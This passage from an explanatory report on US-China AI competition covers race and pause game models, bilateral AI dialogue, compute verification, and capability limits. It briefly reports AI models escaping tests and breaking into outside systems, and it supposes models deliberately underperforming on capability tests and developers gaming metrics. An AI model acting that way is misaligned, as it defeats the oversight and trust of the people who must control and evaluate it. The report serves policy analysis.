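Aschenbrenner also argued that "a healthy lead gives us room to maneuver". The leader could use part of its lead to make AI safe during an intelligence explosion, then rely on its strength to set up an international safety regime. The race models discussed earlier support part of this, since a larger gap lets the leader take more precautions. But Rendall and colleagues find it unclear how the rest would work. The United States would have to reach superintelligence without provoking a Chinese attack, and then either intimidate China into accepting its rules or disarm it with acceptable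 losses. It would also have to want to use its lead for safety.

Supporters of racing rarely explain what the winner would do next. Mateusz, a writer at the research group Convergence Analysis, counts Anthropic's Dario Amodei as an exception. Amodei proposes that a coalition of democracies pull ahead in AI, then share the benefits with countries that support its strategy. This would give many countries a reason to welcome the coalition's victory, but it would do less to reassure China's leaders, because Amodei also wants "robust military superiority" and hopes for an "eternal 1991", a reference to the year the Soviet Union collapsed.

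In Kreps and colleagues, Sarah Kreps argues for a faster, more open race because it would shorten the uncertain years before AGI. She compares those years with 1945 to 1962, when the United States and the Soviet Union knew little about each other's capabilities and went through crises in Berlin, Korea and Cuba. She adds that AGI, once developed, could help leaders predict how a rival would react to actions such as sanctions or a blockade.

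If the uncertain period lasts 20 years and carries a 1% risk of war each year, the total risk is about 18%. If a race cut the period to 5 years at the same yearly risk, the total would fall to about 5%. But if the race also raised the yearly risk to 4%, the total would be about 18% again. Racing therefore reduces the total risk only if it does not make each year much more dangerous. Miles Brundage, writing in the same collection, expects that racing would do so, because developers in a hurry cut corners.

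Kreps's argument also assumes that AGI is 15 to 30 years away and that governments can tell roughly how far along their rivals are. If AGI is only a few years away, racing can save much less time.

### The Manhattan Trap

People who want to race usually assume that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage, and that governments understand this. Katzke and Futerman's *The Manhattan Trap* accepts both assumptions and argues that they make a race extremely dangerous.

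If China's leaders understand what the United States is building, they have a reason to attack it before it is finished. Katzke and Futerman see only three ways to avoid a serious risk of war, and each has a flaw:

- **China does not understand the stakes.** In that case it is not racing, and the United States has no need to race either.
- **The project stays secret.** This is unlikely, because such a project would need huge data centres, a great deal of electricity and many researchers.
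- **China expects to win.** The race must then be very close, so the United States has no healthy lead to spend on safety.

Spying creates a similar problem. The United States gains little from winning the race if Chinese spies can steal the research, but keeping the research secure gives China more reason to attack.

The same assumptions make losing control both worse and more likely. Losing control of a system that could defeat every army would be terrible, and the rapid improvement that a decisive advantage requires would leave little time to develop new safety methods. Even a system that stayed under control could lead to the concentration of power discussed earlier.

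The argument against racing is strongest against people who are sure that superintelligence would bring a sudden, decisive lead. Someone who sees only a 10% chance of that can consistently favor racing, though they also have less to gain from it. A rival that fears such a lead also might not attack to prevent it. RAND researchers who studied preventive war over AGI thought it unlikely. The objection about losing control is harder to answer, because progress fast enough to make a lead decisive would also make the system hard to test.

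But the argument does not settle what a state should do if its rival is already racing. A Chinese superintelligence could escape control whether or not Americans were trying to build one too.

### Is the prize real?

*Against racing to AGI* gives reasons to doubt that the winner would gain as much as supporters of racing expect. AI may improve in many steps, none of them decisive. A country whose AI was at level 30 might dominate a rival at level 15, but not a rival at level 29. The leader would find it hard to open a large gap, because the rival could steal its models or sabotage its data centres. In 2025, people generally put AI companies' security at level 2 or 3 on a five-level scale, where only the top level reliably stops the most capable state hackers.

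An intelligence explosion could still give one country a large lead, but it would also make it more likely that nobody controlled the leading system, in which case no country would have won.

Doubts about the prize also make losing less frightening, which removes part of the reason to race. Mateusz warns that a race for an unattainable prize could leave both countries worse off, with more powerful weapons and more suspicion. He adds that AI might be capable enough to devastate civilisation without being reliable enough to give one country control of the others.

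Rendall and colleagues name three risks of a race, which are losing it, causing a war, and losing control of the AI. At most one country can win, and nothing guarantees that it would be the United States. Countries in earlier arms races also risked defeat and war, but battleships and missiles could not take power. In a 2023 survey that Rendall and colleagues cite, 40% of AI researchers saw at least an even chance that power-seeking AI would emerge by 2043. The worry is therefore common among experts, but the survey is weak evidence of how likely a disaster is, since power-seeking AI might lack power or be easy to stop.

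A misaligned Chinese AI system could harm Americans as much as a misaligned American one. Rendall and colleagues therefore want countries to share what they learn about making AI safe, even with rivals. During the Cold War, the United States gave the Soviet Union information about permissive action links, devices that help prevent unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. A state that decided to race could still share AI safety methods, although some might also make its rival's AI more useful.

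### A game of racing or pausing

A simple game shows when these dangers would persuade a selfish state to hold back. Two equally capable states, A and B, each choose to race or pause. A state that races builds superintelligence quickly, and if it wins, there is a 15% chance of a catastrophe that hurts both sides. A state that pauses takes long enough to make its system safe. If both make the same choice, each has an even chance of winning. If only one races, it wins.

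A safe victory is worth 1, a rival's safe victory is worth 0, and a catastrophe costs each state *C*. A's expected payoffs are:

| A's choice | B pauses | B races |
|---|---|---|
| Pause | 0.5 | −0.15*C* |
| Race | 0.85 − 0.15*C* | 0.425 − 0.15*C* |

If B pauses, A gets 0.5 by pausing too and 0.85 − 0.15*C* by breaking the pause. A therefore keeps to the pause if *C* is above about 2.3, which means that the drop from defeat to catastrophe is more than about 2.3 times the drop from victory to defeat.

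If B races, A does better by racing too, however bad a catastrophe would be. The winner will have raced whether or not A does, so the risk of catastrophe stays at 15% and the expected damage stays at 0.15*C*. By racing, A at least gets a 42.5% chance of a safe victory.

When *C* is 1, the race is a prisoner's dilemma. A does better by racing, whatever B does. Each side gets only 0.275 if both race and 0.5 if both pause, but neither can trust the other to keep to a pause. *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, an online post, points out that the popular argument "if we don't build it, then they will" has this structure, and disputes it.

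When *C* is 5, A prefers to pause if B pauses (0.5 against 0.1) and to race if B races (−0.325 against −0.75). Game theorists call this a trust dilemma, or stag hunt. A mutual pause and a mutual race are both stable, and each side would race only for fear that the other will.

A should pause if it thinks the chance that B will pause is above 0.425/(0.15*C* + 0.075), which is about 52% when *C* is 5 and 27% when *C* is 10. Katzke and Futerman likewise argue that the worse a race would be, the less trust an agreement needs. In their example, the payoffs are 10 for mutual restraint, 2 for racing alone, 1 for a mutual race and 0 for holding back while the other side races. With those payoffs, an 11% chance that the rival will hold back is enough to justify restraint.

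*Against racing to AGI* moves from a prisoner's dilemma to a trust dilemma in stages. It starts with payoffs of 3 for mutual restraint, 4 for racing alone, 2 for a mutual race and 0 for holding back alone. The dangers of a race then cut the value of a mutual race from 2 to 1. This gives states a reason to sign an agreement but does not by itself give them a reason to keep it, because racing alone is still worth 4 and mutual restraint 3. The temptation to cheat disappears only after doubts about the prize lower the value of racing alone to 3 and the benefits of cooperation raise the value of mutual restraint to 5.

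### The published models

*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), a RAND paper, reaches a similar condition. According to a later paper, it finds that cooperation can become stable when the misalignment risk outweighs the advantage of moving first. In the simple game, this means that 0.15*C* has to exceed 0.35. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026), also from RAND, finds that adding risks such as misuse and misalignment to a model of the race could create conditions for cooperation.

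Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) chose the 15% risk in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* after looking at surveys of AI researchers, so it is a judgement rather than a measurement. Their model is more realistic than the simple game because a state that races alone can still lose. Under their formulas, a lone racer has about an 82% chance of winning if the two states are equal, luck plays a small part and the winner takes everything.

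This small change means that a very bad catastrophe can justify pausing even if the rival races. The state that pauses still wins 18% of the time, and its victory is always safe, so pausing cuts the risk of catastrophe from 15% to about 12%. Depending on *C* and on the gap between the two states, Roussel and colleagues find four "worlds":

- **Preemption.** If *C* is below about 1.6, equal states both race.
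- **Trust.** If *C* is between about 1.6 and 8.9, equal states will both pause or both race, depending on what each expects of the other.
- **Safe Harmony.** If *C* is above about 8.9, equal states both pause, and each would do so even if the other raced.
- **Subversion.** If one state is ahead, it may pause while the other races to overtake it.

Suppose the leader is ahead by 0.2, a little more than the 0.15 that a state gives up by pausing, and *C* is 2. The leader pauses because it still has a 62% chance of winning. The other state races, and would pause only if *C* were above about 3.6. If the United States is the leader, Chinese leaders' beliefs about the danger of superintelligence may therefore matter more than those of American leaders.

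Roussel and colleagues present the pause in their model as a moratorium, but one state still builds superintelligence and wins, so the model describes a slower and safer race. They also argue that governments are coming to see loss of control as more costly, citing expert statements, opinion polls and the 2023 Bletchley Declaration, in which 28 countries expressed concern about catastrophic risks from AI. This evidence shows that the worry has spread, but not that any government's *C* is high enough to make it pause. Two of the paper's authors are affiliated with the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban on superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe. Leonard Dung co-wrote this paper, *Against racing to AGI* and the paper by Rendall and colleagues, so the agreement among the three is not independent confirmation.

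Tan (2026) reaches a much bleaker conclusion in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*. In the model, two states are already racing and each must decide whether to deploy AGI first. Suppose a safe AGI is worth 1 to the state that deploys first and nothing to the other, deploying lowers that state's payoff by 0.2, and there is a 15% chance of a catastrophe that lowers each state's payoff by 10. Deploying first is then worth 0.85 − 1.5 − 0.2 = −0.85, while letting the rival deploy is worth −1.5. A rational state therefore deploys first, even though it expects to be worse off than if neither had deployed.

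Tan calls the range of cases in which this happens the "suicide region". A worse catastrophe makes the region larger. If the catastrophe is a loss of 20, deploying first is worth −2.35 and following is worth −3, so going first is still better by 0.65. A state that waits in Tan's race is still exposed to its rival's mistakes. Under nuclear deterrence, by contrast, a state that holds its fire can preserve the peace, so a more destructive war gives it more reason to wait.

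The result depends on the rival deploying an equally risky system if the first state waits. If both waited, each would avoid the loss. Even a short delay could matter if the rival used it for safety work that cut the risk to 10%. Letting the rival go first would then carry an expected loss of 10% of the damage instead of 15%, and waiting would be better if the damage from a catastrophe exceeded 13. Tan's model explains why a race can be hard to stop near the end, but it offers much less guidance on whether a state should start one.

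Tan's main proposal for changing the prize is to share it. In the example where a catastrophe's harm is set at 10, the losing side would have to receive about 47% of the value of AGI for states to stop deploying too early. A military advantage would be very hard to share in this way.

### What turns a prisoner's dilemma into a problem of trust?

The simple game can reproduce most of these disagreements if one assumption changes at a time:

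| Assumption | A pauses if B pauses | A pauses even if B races |
|---|---|---|
| The simple game | *C* above 2.3 | Never |
| Losing safely is worth 0.3 instead of 0 | *C* above 1.3 | Never |
| A lone racer wins 82% of the time, as in Roussel and colleagues' model | *C* above 1.6 | *C* above 8.9 |
| A mutual race raises the risk from 15% to 25% | *C* above 2.3 | *C* above 3.75 |
| A thinks its own AI carries a 10% risk and B's a 20% risk | *C* above 4 | Never |
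| A lasting pause is worth 0.9 to each side | Always | Never |

The row with a 25% risk shows the most persuasive argument in the Manhattan Trap. If two racers are more dangerous than one, because they cut more corners or go to war, a state raises the risk of catastrophe by joining its rival in the race. A state that fears catastrophe enough should then stay out even if its rival races.

Trusting one's own engineers more than the rival's has the opposite effect, which Tan calls the "saviour premium". In the simple game, if B races, A's advantage from racing becomes 0.45 + 0.05*C*, so the more A fears a catastrophe, the more it gains by racing. If each side thinks it is the more careful one, both will race for the sake of safety, even though at least one of them must be wrong.

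The value of a lasting pause may be the most important assumption. In the simple game, a pause is worth 0.5 because it only postpones an even contest to dominate the world. But Katzke and Futerman assume that states mainly want to survive. Such a state might be almost as happy with the status quo as with victory, and would have little reason to gamble. They also treat domination by a rival as equivalent to extinction, which makes *C* zero, and in the simple game a state with those views always races. It would pause only if it valued the status quo more than an 85% chance of victory and expected the pause to last.

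These arguments do not settle what a state should do if it is certain that its rival will race regardless. *Against racing to AGI* leaves that question open and argues that such certainty is unrealistic, because a state's own choice affects what its rival does. There is little public evidence that the Chinese government has a crash programme for superintelligence, which strengthens this argument for the United States. An American race could create the situation that would justify it, in which China is also racing and neither side can safely stop alone.

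## What limits have rivals agreed, and could wider ones be checked?

The only clear limit on military AI that the United States and China have put in writing is that people should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. Since then they have agreed to talk about AI and to warn each other of accidents. Neither has agreed to slow down or to let the other check what it is building, and checking would be much harder than it was for missiles.

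### From Lima to Washington

American and Chinese officials held formal talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. When Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Lima, Peru, that November, both endorsed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons", according to the White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2024). Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, told reporters that the two countries had never made such a statement before (White House, *On-the-Record Press Gaggle by APNSA Jake Sullivan*, 2024). China's official summary echoed the pledge, according to the Pakistani newspaper Dawn.

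The pledge required little of either side, since neither was known to want a machine to make that decision. It leaves them free to use AI to detect attacks, plan strikes or write the assessment that a president reads before deciding, and these uses are more likely to cause trouble. Neither leader defined human control or offered a way to check it. The pledge still has some value, because an officer who objects to a plan for more automation can cite it.

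The official talks lapsed after Lima. Trump and Xi agreed in Beijing in May 2026 to restart them, the Chinese foreign ministry confirmed (Xinhua, *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI*, 2026). Xiao Qian, a security scholar at Tsinghua University, thought it remarkable that the two leading AI powers had let more than two years pass since the Geneva meeting (*Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*, 2026).

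The leaders set up the new dialogue during Xi's visit to Washington from 23 to 25 September 2026, and each government published its own account. China calls it the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" and says it will next meet "in November 2026", according to Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026). The White House calls it the "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" and says it will next meet "by" November, according to ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), which quotes both texts. Both governments say it will cover risks and benefits, and both promise a channel for reporting incidents. China also says the two militaries will conclude a memorandum on crisis communication as soon as possible.

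The White House also said that both sides had agreed to use Trump's preferred term, "super intelligence", which does not appear in China's list. An official who took "SI incident" literally could decide that the term did not cover an ordinary model breaking into a hospital's computers, though the choice of term may be only a matter of taste.

### What would the incident channel do?

If an American company's model escaped from a test and broke into a power company in Guangdong, Chinese officials would see an intrusion from American servers and might take it for an NSA attack. A prompt warning from Washington could calm them. Such an incident is plausible because OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in the summer of 2026 and into non-public parts of an Australian government health-statistics service in June.

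Nobody has publicly said who would staff the channel, which incidents would qualify or what either side should do after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). Berkowitz (2026) had raised the same doubt in September in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*. Christopher LaRoche warned in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that without shared criteria, a government could still mistake a technical accident for an attack.

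The United States and the Soviet Union made a similar arrangement in 1971, when they promised to notify each other at once of any accidental or unauthorised incident that might lead to the detonation of a nuclear weapon. An AI channel would be harder to use well. A nuclear accident involves a government's own weapons, but the US government would first have to learn of a runaway model from the company that built it, and OpenAI had not been watching every run. A government could also pass off a deliberate cyberattack as an accident. The other side might also refuse to answer. After the United States shot down a Chinese surveillance balloon in February 2023, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart.

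Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who led the American side of the talks, wanted the dialogue to go further. In a speech on 10 November he said he expected the two countries to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgement in command (The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026)). China's public summary mentioned neither subject. Trump had said in September that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to keep the American lead.

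### What did Trump and Xi agree in Shenzhen?

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, during a summit of Asia-Pacific leaders. According to China's official account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), the two sides agreed to draw up an action plan for a "constructive China-U.S. relationship of strategic stability". The phrase covers trade, drug enforcement and other issues, so it is much broader than the nuclear meaning of strategic stability.

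Bessent made the boldest claim, telling CNBC on 20 November that Trump and Xi had agreed that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved" (AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026)). Such an agreement would go well beyond Lima, because it would cover conventional war. But the claim rests on one American official's description, and neither government is known to have published a text. According to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026), the Chinese foreign ministry said Xi urged both countries to keep AI under human control, but it described no specific mechanism that the leaders had agreed.

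Even if Bessent's account is accurate, "major" and "involved" are vague. A commander could approve an operation on Monday and let a thousand drones choose their own targets until Friday, and a human would still have been involved. The first shots in a crisis might also come from a small patrol that nobody considers a major operation.

On the day he met Xi, Trump said the United States opposed global regulation that could control or stifle AI. Bessent, in the interview about the military agreement, said the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models was for American companies to keep their technological lead. The two governments can want human control of weapons and still race, but these statements suggest that Washington will accept rules about how armies use AI much more readily than rules about how fast companies build it.

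As of early December, there was no public report that the dialogue had held its November exchange. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) reports that the two leaders expect to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December.

### Rules for autonomous weapons, and fewer for nuclear ones

China's foreign ministry repeated that it wants the United Nations to be the main channel for governing AI in Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026). *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty* (The Science Diplomat, November 2026) reports that governments at UN talks in Geneva agreed on 21 November to start developing international rules on autonomous weapons, after 13 years of discussion. Experts have two years to write a text, but the governments did not decide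 whether it will be legally binding. The United States had proposed taking five years to reach a non-binding agreement, and Russia has also resisted binding rules.

A ban on autonomous weapons could be defined so narrowly that it prohibits very little. China has said for years that it wants to ban fully autonomous weapons, but it defines the unacceptable ones as those that, among other things, nobody can stop once they have started. A drone with a working recall button would escape such a ban, even if no one had time to press it. Compliance would also be difficult to check, because a drone that needs a person's permission to fire may look identical to one that doesn't, and its owner could remove the requirement with a software update once a war began.

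New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear forces, expired on 5 February 2026, while governments were discussing new rules for AI. It had allowed each side 1,550 deployed warheads and up to 18 inspections a year. The inspections stopped in 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed, and Russia suspended its participation in 2023. China has never accepted a limit of this kind.

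Trump wants a three-way agreement with Russia and China. He, Xi and Vladimir Putin met in Shenzhen on 19 November and issued a declaration with broad language on reducing nuclear risks, but announced no limits, timetable or means of verification (EconoTimes' *Trump's Asia Summit Yields Broad Pledges but No Arms-Control Deal* (2026)). A country worried that its rival's AI will one day find its missiles can therefore build more missiles without breaking any treaty. New START had good methods of inspection, but they did not save it once Russia and the United States fell out over Ukraine, and an AI agreement could fail in the same way.

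### Why is AI so hard to inspect?

An arms control agreement needs enough inspection to catch cheating, but not so much that the inspectors learn how to defeat the country they are inspecting. Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman argued in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2020) that often no amount of inspection meets both conditions.

Missile limits were fairly easy to check without exposing weapon designs. Satellites can photograph a silo without revealing how to build the missile inside. Under New START, inspectors could count a missile's warheads while covers hid the warheads' design.

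AI has no obvious equivalent of the cover. Vaynman and Tristan Volpe argue in their essay for Kreps and colleagues that military and civilian AI are so alike that an inspector would have to examine a system closely to tell which it was, and would learn its secrets by doing so. From outside, a data centre that trains a model to design medicines looks the same as one that trains a model to find submarines. The two differ in the training data and in the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, and anyone who copies the weights has the model.

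An agreement could avoid the need to tell the two apart by limiting all very large AI projects, whatever their purpose. Inspectors would then have to measure only size, which is why most proposals for verification concentrate on chips.

### Counting chips and watching data centres

Monitoring of this kind would have four stages, and each has its own weakness.

1. **Register the chips.** Only a few factories can make the most advanced chips, so inspectors could record each one as it leaves. But millions are already in use, some of them smuggled, and China would have to let foreigners into its own chip plants.

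2. **Find the data centres.** An H200 needs about 1.4 kilowatts once cooling and other equipment are included, so 100,000 of them need 140 megawatts, as much as more than 100,000 American homes. Satellites and electricity records should reveal a site like that. They would probably miss one with a few hundred chips.

3. **Check that the chips are where they should be.** Inspectors would not have to look at all of them. If 1% of the chips at a large site are missing, a random check of 300 has a 95% chance of finding at least one gap. If only 0.1% are missing, inspectors have to check about 3,000. Neither check would find chips that never went on the register.

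4. **Check what the chips have been doing.** Yonadav Shavit proposed a method in *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (2023). Each chip would occasionally record a fingerprint of the model it was working on, and the developer would keep a full record of the training. Inspectors would pick a stretch of that record, repeat the computation and see whether the fingerprints matched.

The last stage again risks exposing secrets, because somebody has to repeat the computation with the developer's data and weights. The two countries could do this in a sealed facility that they had built together and that neither could take data out of, but nobody has shown that two hostile intelligence services would trust it. Reinforcement learning adds another difficulty, because a model learning by trial and error spends much of its time attempting tasks, which from outside looks a lot like serving customers.

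Better methods also make a limit on size leak over time. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026) that the company trained most of its 2026 Claude models with fewer than 10^26 operations. An H200 running at 40% of its top speed for 16-bit arithmetic performs about 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, so a run of 10^26 operations takes about 32,000 of them 90 days. Ho and colleagues estimated in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (December 2025) that better methods cut the computing needed for a given level of ability by a factor of about six each year. If that continued, a secret project could reach the 2026 level with far less:

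| Years of further progress | H200s needed for a 90-day run | Electricity |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 32,000 | 45 megawatts |
| 1 | 5,400 | 7.5 megawatts |
| 2 | 900 | 1.3 megawatts |
| 3 | 150 | 0.2 megawatts |

After three years the project would use about as much electricity as a large supermarket. The table is probably too pessimistic about a world with a working agreement, because a limit on computing would slow researchers, who need large experiments to discover better methods. The project would also end up with 2026-level AI, not superintelligence. Even so, inspectors would have to keep lowering the limit, and each cut would bring more universities and ordinary businesses under it.

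Verification can be useful even if inspectors are not certain to catch a cheat. If spies, satellites and informers together have a 15% chance each month of exposing a secret project, they would have an 86% chance of exposing a year-long project before it is finished, but only a 39% chance if it takes three months. Verification is therefore much more promising while dangerous AI takes a long time to build, and could fail when AI research speeds up sharply.

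### Could the chips enforce the rules themselves?

Some researchers would rather build the limits into the hardware. In one design, the maker would give each chip a secret key and a small secure processor. The chip would work only with a licence signed by both governments, and the licence would expire after a certain amount of computing. Other designs would let chips work alone or in small groups but slow the connections needed to link thousands of them.

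A chip could also help to prove where it is. A trusted server sends it a message, and the chip signs a reply with its key. Since no signal travels faster than light, a chip whose reply arrives within 10 milliseconds of the message being sent cannot be more than 1,500 kilometres from the server. A slow reply does not show that the chip is farther away, because the network may be busy.

These guarantees would reveal much less than a human inspector would, since a licence does not show what a model has learned. But they would not cover older chips, and new ones take years to design and produce. A state would also have the chips in its own laboratories, with plenty of time to extract the keys. Sealed cases that erase the key when opened would make this harder, but they probably would not stop a major intelligence service for long.

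The political objection may be more serious. If a licence needs two signatures, each government can shut down the other's data centres by refusing to sign, and the temptation to do so would be greatest in a crisis. If licences instead renewed automatically unless both governments objected, neither could shut down the other's data centres on its own, even to stop cheating. Suspicion of a hidden off switch has already caused trouble. In July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over fears that the H20, a chip it had designed for the Chinese market, had a hidden back door. Nvidia denied that it did.

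### A cartel of states and companies

Vaynman and Volpe doubt that ordinary arms control can work for AI and propose a "cartel" of leading states and firms. A business cartel restricts supply so that its members can share the profits. Members of an AI cartel could similarly use their control of chips and the best models to decide who else gets them. Companies would have to belong because they know far more about the technology than governments do. A member that cheated would risk losing access to the others' chips and customers, a more immediate penalty than a UN complaint.

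After India tested a nuclear device in 1974, the United States and the Soviet Union joined other suppliers in restricting nuclear exports, despite their bitter rivalry. This precedent is good evidence that enemies can cooperate to keep a technology from other countries. But both went on building warheads, so it does little to show that they can restrain each other.

A cartel would also have little influence over anyone who didn't need it. It couldn't control the models that Chinese developers give away, such as Kimi K3.1 Pro. American and Chinese companies that agreed to limit what they sell would probably need an exemption from competition law. And if a few governments and companies together controlled the most powerful AI, everyone else would struggle to hold them to account.

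### Would a moratorium or a joint project work?

Some campaigners want to stop the race altogether. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute called for a ban on superintelligence, to be lifted only with scientific agreement and strong public support. No major power has adopted the idea. Models of the race suggest that selfish states might accept a mutual pause if they feared a catastrophe enough and trusted each other to comply, so a pause would depend heavily on whether anyone could check compliance.

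*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that opposes building superintelligence soon, describes what checking would involve. The agreement would forbid training runs above 10^24 operations, about a hundredth of the scale in the table, and monitor any group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s. An H100 is about as fast as an H200, so 16 of them would take around five years to reach the limit, which gives inspectors a large margin for error. The agreement would also require closing or supervising most of an industry in which companies have invested hundreds of billions of dollars, and would restrict some research into better methods, which can be done on a whiteboard.

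A ban without checks could leave a country that obeys it worse off than no ban would. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 had no inspections. The Soviet Union signed it and then secretly expanded its weapons programme, which eventually employed tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. Soviet officials blamed bad meat, and the United States could not prove its suspicions for over a decade.

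Rivals could also build advanced AI together. *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (2023), by Jason Hausenloy, Andrea Miotti and Claire Dennis, proposes a single international laboratory, with a moratorium on such work everywhere else. American and Chinese scientists working there would see what the project was doing, which would mostly solve the problem of inspecting it. If both countries owned the result, neither would have to fear that the other would use it first.

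The United States proposed something like this in 1946. The Baruch Plan would have put all dangerous nuclear work under an international authority. The Americans wanted to keep their bombs until inspections were in place, but the Soviet Union wanted them to destroy the bombs first. Either order would have left one side exposed for a time, and the plan failed. An AI project would face the same dispute over who hands over chips and models first, and the United States would give up more because it is ahead. Someone would still have to search for secret laboratories outside the project, and scientists who went home could take what they had learned with them. If the partners quarrelled, both might be closer to superintelligence than if they had never cooperated.

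### OpenAI's moving limits

On 30 November 2026, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed a more modest plan, in which developers would agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, according to *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (The Next Web, November 2026). The limits would rise over time, and a developer would have to show that it had adequate safeguards before passing each one. Altman and Brockman said they would rather never build superintelligence than surrender human control.

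Any such plan needs a way to measure ability. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. Lower scores are better. The model reads part of a text and gives each possible next word a probability. Perplexity is the inverse of the geometric mean of the probabilities it gave to the words that actually followed. If those were 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8, their geometric mean is the cube root of 1/64, or 1/4, so the perplexity is 4. The model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among four equally likely words each time.

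Perplexity is a single number that improves smoothly as models get better, and a tester can measure it quickly on new text that the developer has never seen. But it is an odd way to compare AI with people, because language models overtook people at predicting the next word years ago, when they were still very bad at most jobs.

Kaplan published Anthropic's own figures four days later and offered to cooperate. He also argued that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable, that developers could easily game it, and that limiting it would push them towards more reinforcement learning. The last objection is the most worrying, because training by trial and error can make a model much better at hacking or research without making it better at predicting text. A company could therefore stay under the limit while its models became more dangerous.

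The alternatives have problems too. Limits on computing power don't capture better methods, which Kaplan thinks have produced most recent progress. Tests of practical tasks come closer to measuring the abilities people fear, but a developer could train a model to do badly on them, or a capable model might do so on its own. A combination would be harder to cheat than any single measure, but it would give companies more to dispute.

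Any limit that bound only American companies would let Chinese ones catch up. Dario Amodei also called in September for developers to slow down. He argued that this would require cooperation with China, but insisted that China must not become the dominant AI power. According to ChinaTechNews, Trump at first called fears that AI could threaten humanity's existence a "sick conspiracy" to help China. China's leaders and state-backed media accused Amodei of fearmongering to help the United States.
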